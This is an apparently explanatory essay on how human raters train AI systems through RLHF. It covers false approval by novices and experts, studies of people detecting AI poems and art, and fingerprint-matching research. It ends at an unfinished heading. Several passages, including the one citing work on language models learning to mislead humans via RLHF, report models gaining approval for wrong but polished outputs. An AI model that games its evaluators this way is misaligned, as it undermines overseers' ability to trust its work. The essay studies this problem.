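# Whose judgment counts when AI outputs fool non-expert evaluators

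## How human ratings train AI systems, and how a wrong output earns a good one

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to tell them which outputs are good. A *rater* is a person whose judgment of an output is used to train, test or approve an AI system. Some raters are contractors working through a queue of answers, some are doctors or programmers hired for their knowledge, and some are ordinary users who click on the reply they prefer out of two. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, trace the practice to the observation that people can often recognise a good output even when nobody can write down a formula for one. This is plausible for a dinner invitation but less certain for a tax return or a program of several thousand lines, where only someone who knows where to look may see the mistake.

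### From a verdict to a trained model

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes a large model at this stage that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Developers correct this behaviour in several stages of further training. The stage that depends on raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward, and in RLHF that reward comes indirectly from people.

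Developers first train the language model on examples of good responses. The model then writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because people give marks out of ten inconsistently, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison may hide how strong the preference is. A rater who finds one answer slightly smoother records the same vote as a rater who has spotted a dangerous error in the other.

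Training needs verdicts on far more outputs than people could read, so developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This *reward model* learns to predict human ratings, and its predictions become the training signal for the language model. In the usual design, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each response a score r. The gap between two scores then fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B:

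P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to about 95% if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices raters made. The formula doesn't include whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only so far as raters notice it and vote accordingly.

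In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

r − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models assign probabilities to the same text, and β is the weight the developer gives the penalty. A large β limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes but doesn't correct them.

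In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the preference data and reward models, so RLHF becomes a continuing process. Some use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. Others have another language model do part of the rating, which is cheap but may pass on that model's biases. When an answer can be checked mechanically, as in a mathematics problem with a known solution, developers can base the reward on that check instead of on raters. Lambert treats this last method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a complement to RLHF, which is mainly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

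Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts the decisions a developer must make about human raters into who may rate, what the instructions ask, how to validate the answers and how to combine them. Validation is the weak step when the material is difficult. A developer can compare a rater's answers with answers its own staff prepared, but this helps only as far as the staff are right. It can also measure how often raters agree, but raters also agree when they all overlook the same error.

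Ratings still matter after training. Jafari and colleagues list their use in safety classifiers (models that learn from human labels to separate safe from unsafe content), in benchmarks that treat human ratings as the correct answer, and in decisions about deployment. They also report that most major RLHF papers give no figures on agreement among their raters. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used votes from the same site to train a reward model. If a developer trains on such votes and then cites its place on the leaderboard, any weakness that the voters share will inflate the model's scores both in training and on the leaderboard.

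### True quality, the rating and the prediction

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easily confused. *True quality* is what the developer wants from the output, such as a program that gives the right results or an answer that is true. The *rating* is the verdict a person gives in practice, usually alone and short of time. The *prediction* is the reward model's estimate of that rating. Training directly optimizes only the prediction. It improves true quality as long as the prediction follows the rating and the rating follows true quality, but either relationship can fail.

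To illustrate the second kind of break, suppose a company asks a model for a Java program that adds up a list of payments in cents. The model's first attempt crashes when the list is empty. A hurried rater tests it on a list of three small payments and an empty list, sees the crash and rejects the program. After a round of training, the model writes a version that handles the empty list and has tidy comments. It passes both tests, and the rater approves it.

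However, both versions store the total in cents as a 32-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Once the payments reach $21,474,836.47, one more cent turns the total into a negative number of about the same size. The company pays out $30 million a year, so neither version works.

| | First attempt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True quality: right total for every list the company will use | Fails | Fails |
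| Rating: the hurried rater's verdict | Reject | Approve |
| Prediction: the reward model's score | −1 | 2 |

By the formula above, a lead of 3 means that the reward model predicts about a 95% chance that a rater will prefer the later version. That prediction is accurate, so the problem is the rating rather than the reward model. A version with a larger number type would have solved the company's problem but received the same rating, so nothing in the rating would lead training to favour it. The comments did improve the rating, because the rater could see them.

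The rater in this example is realistic. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues watched how people with programming experience judged programs that a model had written. The participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large whole numbers. The collection that supplied the problems had an average of 34 tests per problem. To imitate human raters, the researchers therefore built an automatic reward that was given whenever a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the verdicts of different people correlated with one another at 0.63. Actual correctness, meaning that a program passed every test, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. When the researchers trained models on signals of this kind, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

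Detecting such a gap requires a *ground truth*, a correct answer established independently of the judgment being tested. For a program, it may come from a long series of tests, and for a forecast, from the event itself. Often it is only a more careful human judgment. For the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people working without a time limit decided the right answer. This is a fair standard for judging someone who has three minutes, but the careful readers could still be wrong. In some fields, a ground truth is even harder to establish. A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply to a distressed user has no laboratory test to check it against, as Jafari and colleagues point out, and the effects of the reply may take months to appear.

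When it is known which outputs are actually right or good, the most informative measure of a rater is the *false-approval rate*, the share of wrong or bad outputs that the rater approves. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 50 of them correct, and a rater approves all the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 70% and the false-approval rate is 40%. If training leaves the number of correct programs at 50 but makes 40 of the wrong ones pass the rater's checks, the approval rate rises to 90% and the false-approval rate doubles to 80%. A developer who sees only the approval rate will see a large improvement.

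False approval is also easy to miss when the system is usually right. A rater who accepts every output from a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, despite approving every wrong output, a false-approval rate of 100%.

### Who the raters are

A *novice* is a rater without training or long practice in the output's field, and an *expert* is a rater with either one. A cardiologist rating a contract is therefore a novice. Neither term implies a level of accuracy, because long practice may not have taught someone to tell good work from bad, and only evidence can show whether it has. A *connoisseur* is an expert who judges quality or authorship by trained perception, without explicit rules or measurement, like an art historian who attributes a drawing by looking at it. Much rating of AI output calls for something similar, because a rater deciding which of two essays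 is better, or which reply sounds more caring, usually has no measuring instrument or list of tests.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

RLHF was developed when an attentive adult could see most of what was wrong with a model's answer. That is no longer true for much technical work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the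 skilled people who attempted them.

Those people had about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But they came to each task without background, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would, and someone who already knew the project might well have done better. Most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

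Accounting provides an example from outside computing. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) tested 12 licensed but junior accountants on simplified, well-defined tasks. Its publisher, Mercor, has a stake in the subject because it sells the labour of human experts. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. A developer who hired those accountants to rate the model's work would be asking them to judge answers that most of them could not have produced. They might still judge well, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it, but the usual reason for trusting their ratings would be gone.

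The lead does not extend to every kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the systems are furthest ahead where a machine can check the answer, which is also where developers can most easily do without raters. But plenty of code and accounts reach users without automated tests, and a person approves them by reading them. METR's staff could see what was wrong with the evaluation designs because designing evaluations is their job, while a novice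 would have had to judge the designs by how they read.

A developer may want more than skill from a rater, and Coyne distinguishes three ways to use a rater's verdict. A developer may treat it as evidence that an output is true or harmful, in which case it is only as useful as the rater's ability to tell. A developer may instead give raters authority to settle how a system should behave because they represent the public. Or raters may merely imitate the developer's own views, which leaves the developer to judge both what is true or harmful and how the system should behave. An experienced engineer can tell whether a program will overflow but has no special claim to decide how blunt a chatbot should be with the bereaved. A rater's ability to tell a good output from one that only looks good is therefore a separate question from their standing to decide what counts as good.

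## What passing a novice's judgment shows

Headlines about AI-generated poems and pictures often conflate three claims: that people cannot tell the output from expert work, that they prefer it, and that it is as good as expert work. An experimenter can test the first two by asking people. The third is about the work itself, so people's answers can settle it only with further assumptions.

People may even prefer AI outputs that they can identify as AI-made, as van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues found in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). They paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with 50 pictures in similar styles from the image generator DALL·E 2. In one experiment, 127 participants who did not know that AI was involved chose the picture they liked more. In another, 137 people who knew that each pair contained one AI picture tried to find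 it. Both groups picked the AI picture more often than chance would predict. The AI pictures that people liked most also tended to be the easiest to spot (a correlation of 0.42 across the pairs), so the features that identified them as AI-made may have been part of their appeal.

### From the raters' answers to the quality of the work

Someone who concludes that an output is as good as expert work because raters could not tell them apart is relying on an argument like this:

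1. Raters saw the outputs and the expert work without labels and sorted them no better than chance.
2. If the outputs were worse, these raters would have noticed, and would have taken what they noticed as a sign of AI.
3. The outputs and the expert work were fair samples of each.
4. Therefore the outputs are as good as expert work.

The argument from preference needs fair samples too, and it assumes that raters prefer whichever work is better.

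Even the claim that raters did no better than chance can be weaker than it sounds, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by a language model. They judged 54% of the poets' poems and 52% of the model's to be human-written. Those results are consistent with guessing, but with only 150 judgments of each kind of poem, they are also consistent with readers calling human poems human about 13 percentage points more often than AI poems.

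The assumption that raters would have noticed worse work is harder to defend. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained people did no better than chance at telling human-written stories, news articles and recipes from text by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The researchers then tried three quick kinds of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and human and machine texts side by side. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, with no significant improvement across the three kinds of text, and evaluators often gave contradictory reasons for their verdicts. If fooling such readers showed that a model wrote as well as people, GPT-3 would already have met that standard and its successors would have had little left to improve, a conclusion that few people who have used both GPT-3 and a current model would accept.

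### A score below chance

The best-known experiment of this kind shows that raters can notice a difference and still draw the wrong conclusion. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, without selecting for quality. Each of 1,634 participants read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time.

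This is only slightly below 50%, but over so many judgments it is very unlikely to be luck. Coin tosses would have given about 8,170 right answers on average, and would have landed within about 125 of that figure 95% of the time. The participants fell short by about 560. The result also held in a statistical model that allowed for some poems looking more human than others. Participants called the AI poems human about 7 percentage points more often than the real poets' work, so reversing every answer would have given a score of 53.4%. They were responding to a real difference between the two groups of poems but misinterpreting it.

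A second experiment suggests what readers were responding to. Porter and Machery had 696 people rate ten of the poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. For overall quality, the AI poems scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and each of the five AI poems scored higher than all five human ones. Porter and Machery propose that inexperienced readers found the AI poems easier to follow, expected AI to write badly, and so took their own enjoyment as evidence of a human author. In the first experiment, participants explaining their verdicts used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. Once the analysis accounted for readers' ratings, the AI poems were no longer more likely to be called human.

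Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 230 people in the second experiment who had to guess the author. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that the reader called it human was 11.5 percentage points higher, and this held for both AI and human poems. Readers rated the poems before guessing, which fits the idea that enjoyment influenced the guess. But Chen and colleagues point out that something else in a reader's response, such as a sense of intention behind the poem, could have raised both the rating and the chance of guessing "human".

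In one of two replies that challenge what the poetry study tested, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) objects to the study's title, which called AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. Davis shows that a crude rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly: attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas in one of two common rhyme schemes. The rule's few mistakes on human poems include all five of Shakespeare's own sonnets. Davis devised the rule after studying these poems, so it was bound to suit them. It also correctly attributed 85% of an anthology of 702 poems to humans, though that tests only how it treats human work. Still, the rule shows that the study's poems could be told apart, even though the participants did not do so. Davis expects that people who saw five examples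 of each kind beforehand would score very high. Brief training did little for Clark and colleagues' evaluators, but a rhyming four-line stanza is much easier to spot than anything in the GPT-3 prose they judged.

Jen Benka, a poet and former head of the Academy of American Poets, made other objections in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry’s Death*. The participants had little experience of poetry, with about 90% reading it a few times a year or less. Rhyme is the only quality on the rating form that is a definite formal feature anyone can recognise, and Benka suspects that it skewed the results in ChatGPT's favour. Of the AI poems, 89% rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. However, inexperience may not be the whole explanation. Porter and Machery found that participants with more background in poetry did no better, although there were few of them. In *Characterizing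 Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry recognised 45% of 240 AI poems and 42.5% of 80 human ones. That is also worse than guessing, although with so few human poems it could be bad luck.

### Which works went into the test

The conclusion also depends on which works the experimenter shows. Davis notes that one of ChatGPT's supposed imitations of Chaucer was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and that another poem began with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson. Readers who admired those lines were admiring the work of Chaucer or Dickinson. Davis also observes that most of the human poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and suggests that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker might have been better received.

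The largest public test of AI pictures used a heavily selected set. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which were which. About 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%. According to the blog's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the organiser discarded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, avoided the most recognisable AI style, and left out human pictures with obvious signs of a human maker. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can detect subtle differences in quality. But the AI pictures had already passed the scrutiny of the hobbyists who submitted them and of an organiser who turned many away, so the result applies to the best pictures those people could get from an image generator, not to typical ones.

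Some participants did much better than others. Professional artists averaged 66% correct, and five people got 49 of the 50 right. A digital artist who tried an early version picked out an AI picture of a ruined gateway that the organiser had especially liked. The artist complained that its ornament was not a worn-down version of anything, and that details on one side had no counterpart on the other.

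Images from newer generators are harder to recognise as AI-made. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognised about 71% of AI images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. With text, familiarity with AI seems to help more than a short lesson does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for their own writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific cues. A finding that people cannot tell therefore applies to the particular people and outputs tested, and it can stop being true when either changes.

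### How much an approval is worth

A rater who is often fooled may still provide some evidence. Suppose a model produces 200 outputs and half are right. A novice approves 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, or 90 right and 80 wrong. Of the outputs the novice approves, 53% are right, compared with 50% of all outputs. An expert who also approves 90% of the right outputs, but only 20% of the wrong ones, approves 90 right and 20 wrong, so 82% of the outputs the expert approves are right.

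To see where the difference comes from, let R be the number of right outputs and W the number of wrong ones. The rater approves a share *a* of the right outputs and a share *f* of the wrong ones, so *f* is the false-approval rate. The approved pile then holds *a*R right outputs and *f*W wrong ones, and the odds that an approved output is right are

(*a*R) / (*f*W) = (R / W) × (*a* / *f*)

A rater's approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a ratio. The ratio is the share of correct outputs the rater approves divided by the share of incorrect outputs they approve. The novice approves 90% of correct outputs and 80% of incorrect ones, so the ratio is 1.125, and the novice's approval turns even odds into 1.125 to 1. The expert approves 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, so the ratio is 4.5. Both approve correct outputs equally often, so the expert's advantage comes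 entirely from rejecting more incorrect ones. If a rater approves everything, the ratio is 1 and approval leaves the odds unchanged.

Chen and colleagues' analysis of the art test gives real figures for the same calculation, if we count a verdict of "human" as approval and human-made pictures as the right ones.

| Rater | Approves right or human-made items | Approves wrong or AI-made items | Ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
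|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in the example | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Expert in the example | 90% | 20% | 4.50 | 82% |
| Art test, all pictures | 63% | 42% | 1.50 | 60% |
| Art test, the respondent's favourite | 87% | 68% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Art test, the same pictures judged by others | 65% | 46% | 1.41 | 59% |

People judged their favourite picture to be human-made far more often than other people did, whether a human or an AI had made it. A verdict of "human" was therefore slightly weaker evidence when it came from someone who had chosen the picture as their favourite than when it came from someone else. People rarely judged their favourite to be AI-made, but when they did, their verdict was stronger evidence because it went against their inclination.

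The novice in the example shows a similar pattern, rejecting 10 of the 100 right outputs and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the rejected outputs are wrong, so a developer learns more from this novice's rejections than from the approvals. Adding novices helps slowly. Thirteen would have to approve the same output to provide as much evidence as the one expert's approval, and that assumes their mistakes are unrelated.

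### Sound form and unsound substance

A novice's false-approval rate will be high wherever the visible features of good work are easier to produce than good work itself. Legal writing is a clear example because its strict form is visible on every page. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The official jury of procurement-law experts marked the models' drafts by the usual standards, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100.

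At first glance the judgments looked polished and formally correct, and the jury had the impression that they were legally valid until it read them carefully. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet each earned 7 of the 10 points for style and language, but only 30 and 23 of the 90 for substance, for totals of 37 and 30. Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, earned 3 for style and 5 for substance, a total of 8. All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions. The drafts cited articles that did not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point, and GPT-4.1 argued at length about a problem that was not in the case. These models date from 2025, so their marks don't show how a current model would score. The jury's first impression is more likely to hold for current models, because it concerns how experienced lawyers read, and newer models write at least as fluently.

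Until recently, form was a fair guide to substance. A person who could write like a procurement judge had almost certainly spent years reading procurement law, and had learned the law along with the phrasing. A language model can learn the phrasing without the law, because thousands of judgments share the same headings, formulas and tone, while the correct outcome depends on the facts of one dispute and the exact wording of a statute. A reader who relies on form will then approve right and wrong judgments at nearly the same rate, so the approval ratio will be close to 1.

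Readers also rely on form when checking becomes laborious. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several unnamed language models over three rounds of tasks. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, and as the tasks became denser they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. A marking scheme alone does not prevent this. Karp and colleagues gave another model, GPT-4o, the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same three judgments. It awarded between 85 and 90 points, including 28 out of 30 each time for the legal provisions, for which the jury had given zero.

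### Passing an expert's judgment

An expert's approval, like a novice's, has limits, as the sociologist Harry Collins showed in a test that involved no AI. Collins had never worked as a physicist, but he had spent some three decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that violent cosmic events produce. In the test, which Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers in that field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven of the researchers could not decide which answers were the physicist's, and the other two chose Collins's.

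Collins had acquired what he and his colleague Robert Evans call *interactional expertise*, a command of a field's language that is learned by talking with its practitioners and does not include the ability to do its practical work. They contrast it with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do that work, which here might mean building a detector or analysing its data. The researchers' verdict was good evidence about the seven answers, because nine specialists had looked for signs of an outsider and found none that decided the matter. It was poor evidence that Collins could do a physicist's job, because the test did not require him to do it.

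A developer who relies on expert raters faces the same gap. An expert who finds nothing wrong with a model's answer gives the developer a reason to trust that answer, but trusting the model with a different kind of task requires evidence from that kind of task. An examiner can often assume that a person who explains a method well can also carry it out, because people usually learn the two together. Collins is an exception, and such exceptions may be much more common among systems trained mainly on text.

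Experts' judgment also depends on what they are looking for. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists several experiments in which specialists failed to identify AI-written text in their own field. Eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not pick out AI-written personal statements from applicants, and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice on mental health from an expert's. In a third experiment, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. They were therefore about 1.5 times as likely to call a text human when a person had written it as when AI had, a ratio no better than the general public managed with pictures. But all these experts were guessing who the author was, and advice can be sound or harmful whoever wrote it. The Polish jury checked the citations because it had to award points for each part of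 a judgment, whereas experts who only have to say whether a text seems human can answer without checking anything.

### Works made to please an audience

The argument so far assumes that an output can be wrong even though the rater likes it, which is doubtful for some kinds of work. If a company sells birthday verses and its customers enjoy them, it is hard to see how a professor of poetry could show that the verses fail. Davis considers the real Whitman poem in the study incomparably better than the imitation, but accepts that preferring the "cheery, shallow AI poem" may be perfectly reasonable. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with eight very short stories, half by AI and half by established authors, and the 964 people who voted preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Fantasy readers are the audience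 for such stories, and on this view pleasing them is the quality that matters, rather than a sign of some further quality.

The argument from preference holds for a good deal of entertainment and decoration. But it makes the choice of raters more important, since only the preferences of the work's own audience count. People who read a poem or two a year are a reasonable audience for a birthday verse but an unlikely one for T. S. Eliot. Trained readers may want something different. In one comparison in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time, far more often than lay readers did.

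The audience's approval may also depend on a mistaken belief. The 1,498 adults in the first experiment of *Bot or not* rated an AI-written story above a human one, but they rated either story higher if they thought a person had written it. In the art test, more than a third of the people who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it. One could call their dislike a prejudice that the blind test exposed, but Benka reads such results more kindly, as a sign that people want another person behind the words. If so, a blind test leaves out something the audience cares about, and some of those respondents would withdraw their approval on learning that an AI had made the picture.

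Pleasing the audience is also often only part of a work's purpose. A reply to someone in distress should comfort them, and they are the best judge of whether it does. But it should also not lead them to stop taking their medication, and their approval doesn't show whether the medical advice was safe.

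## Telling good from bad: experts, novices and crowds

A person who approves unsafe medical advice may be unable to tell it from safe advice, or may sense that something is off but approve anything that isn't plainly wrong. Psychologists treat these as separate properties. *Discrimination* is the ability to respond differently to good and bad items, or to genuine and fake ones. *Response bias* is a general tendency to accept or reject. The false-approval rate depends on both, so even a rater who can't tell good from bad can bring it down to zero by rejecting everything.

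In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate short news texts, nearly all machine-written. They identified a group of "Skeptics", who gave low trust to whatever they read, and a group of "Believers", who gave high trust. A Believer will accept most genuine articles and a Skeptic will reject most fakes, but neither result would show that the person can tell the two apart.

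### Measuring skill separately from leniency

Signal detection theory, developed in the mid-20th century, measures each property separately. In the standard example, a radar operator must decide which dots on a screen are enemy ships (the signal) and which are something else (the noise). Reporting a real ship is a *hit*, and reporting a ship that isn't there is a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity*, or the hit rate, is the share of real ships that the operator reports. *Specificity* is the share of other dots that the operator correctly dismisses, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. If good AI outputs are the signal, a rater's false-alarm rate is the false-approval rate.

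The theory assumes that every item leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, and that signals leave stronger impressions on average. Impressions vary, so a plot of them shows two overlapping bell curves, one for signal and one for noise. The judge accepts any item whose impression passes a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms, so its position reflects the judge's response bias. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Its usual measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), gives that distance in standard deviations:

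d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who accepts 84% of the good items and 16% of the bad ones has a d′ of about 2, while someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A judge who accepts 98% of the good items and 50% of the bad ones also has a d′ of about 2, because this judge tells the items apart just as well but accepts items more readily.

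### Fingerprint examiners and novices

Fingerprint comparison suits this kind of measurement because researchers can use prints whose source they already know. Examiners decide by eye whether the same finger made a print from a crime scene and a print from a suspect. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) chose pairs that were very hard to tell apart and gave 24 each to 44 professional examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education.

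| | Examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger, judged "same" (sensitivity) | 396 of 515 (77%) | 362 of 515 (70%) |
| Different fingers, judged "different" (specificity) | 477 of 541 (88%) | 259 of 541 (48%) |
| Different fingers, judged "same" (false-alarm rate) | 64 of 541 (12%) | 282 of 541 (52%) |
| All pairs judged correctly | 83% | 59% |
| d′ from these counts | 1.9 | 0.5 |

For the examiners, z(76.9%) is 0.74 and z(11.8%) is −1.18, so d′ is 1.92. For the novices, z(70.3%) is 0.53 and z(52.1%) is 0.05, so d′ is 0.48. The groups also differed in response bias. Examiners answered "same" for 44% of the pairs and novices for 61%, although about half of the pairs matched. The examiners had limited time and lacked their usual tools, so we can infer little about police work from their error rate here. The comparison with novices is fairer because both groups faced the same conditions.

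If these people had been tested only on true matches, years of practice would seem to have gained the examiners 7 percentage points. The percentage of correct answers can also mislead. If 90% of the pairs had matched and everyone had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the examiners would have been right 78% of the time and the novices 68%, a gap of 10 points instead of 24. Answering "same" every time would have beaten both groups with 90%, just as a rater can score well by approving everything from a model that is usually right. Robson and colleagues recommend testing people on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, and a developer could likewise test raters on equal numbers of good and bad outputs.

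The ratio used earlier to measure the worth of an approval, the share of right outputs a rater approves divided by the share of wrong ones, is 6.5 for the examiners and 1.35 for the novices. Robson and colleagues advise against using it to measure skill, because it changes with leniency. An examiner who kept a d′ of 1.92 but accepted 52% of the false matches, as the novices did, would recognise about 98% of the true matches, and the ratio would fall to 1.9. That examiner's approvals would be worth less, so the ratio is the right figure for deciding how far to trust an approval. But a developer deciding whom to hire needs to know how well the person can tell good from bad, since an instruction to be stricter can change how lenient they are.

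A short test can give a misleading d′. If a rater approves none of 12 bad outputs, the false-alarm rate is zero and the formula gives infinity. Robson and colleagues avoid this by counting half an error instead of none. The formula also assumes the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true for real decisions.

### Near misses

The examiners' advantage was mostly on non-matching pairs, where they were 40 percentage points ahead. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) looked more closely at which false matches novices accept. They showed 13 examiners and 30 novices three kinds of pairs: two prints of the same finger, prints from different people paired at random, and prints from different people that a police database had ranked as similar. They also added so much visual noise to the images that examiners said too little detail remained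 to make an identification.

The examiners were still right 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the novices. The examiners did about as well on the look-alikes as on the true matches, whereas the novices did far worse on the look-alikes. In another experiment, participants saw each pair for only two seconds, and the examiners again had their largest advantage on the look-alikes. Yet the examiners were no better than novices at recognising prints they had studied a few minutes earlier, and both groups scored around chance. The examiners' skill in comparing prints did not extend to remembering them.

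A novice can see that two fingerprints are similar, but look-alikes from different fingers are similar too. The hard part is telling which small differences rule out a match and which arise because the same finger pressed harder or slipped. A capable language model's wrong outputs are more like the look-alikes than like randomly paired prints, because the model has learned from a great deal of correct work. The Polish judgments with invented citations looked real in every respect that a non-lawyer could check. A developer that tests its raters with crude mistakes, such as an answer to a different question, will probably underestimate how much an expert would add.

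### Caution without accuracy

An obvious remedy is to train the novices. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) describes an experiment that compared novices, new trainees, more experienced trainees and qualified examiners. The new trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones, but they were more reluctant to declare a match. The more experienced trainees had about three and a half years' experience on average and were roughly as accurate as the qualified examiners, who averaged 17.5 years.

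The counts from the larger experiment show how many true matches this kind of caution can miss. Suppose a course made those novices as strict as the examiners, so that they accepted 12% of the false matches instead of 52%, but left their d′ at 0.48. They would then recognise only about 24% of the true matches, down from 70%. If the same thing happened to raters of AI output, a developer who tracked only the false-approval rate would think the course had worked. But the raters would be rejecting about three-quarters of the good outputs, and training on their verdicts would discourage much of what the model did well.

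The developer may still prefer the cautious novices if one bad approval does more harm than several mistaken rejections, as with instructions for a dangerous machine. But it could probably have made them as cautious without a course, by telling them to approve only when they were sure. To find out whether training has improved their ability to tell good outputs from bad, the developer has to measure how often they approve each kind before and after the course.

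Thompson and colleagues suggest that examiners judge a new pair by its similarity to the many earlier pairs they remember. A mark on a print is often ambiguous, and someone who has seen enough matching and non-matching pairs has a better idea of whether to ignore it. This would explain why five weeks achieved so little, since a course can teach the names of features much faster than it can supply cases. However, the experiment compared separate groups rather than following the same trainees over time. If the weaker trainees had left the job by the third year, those who remained would look good even if practice had taught them little. The matching prints also came from real cases, where the true source is uncertain.

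Fatigue may also make raters stricter. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts, then declined after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake". Half of the participants rated no more than 12 texts, so the later figures come from an unusually persistent minority. Still, a contractor may read far more than 30 outputs in a day.

### Many novices in place of one expert

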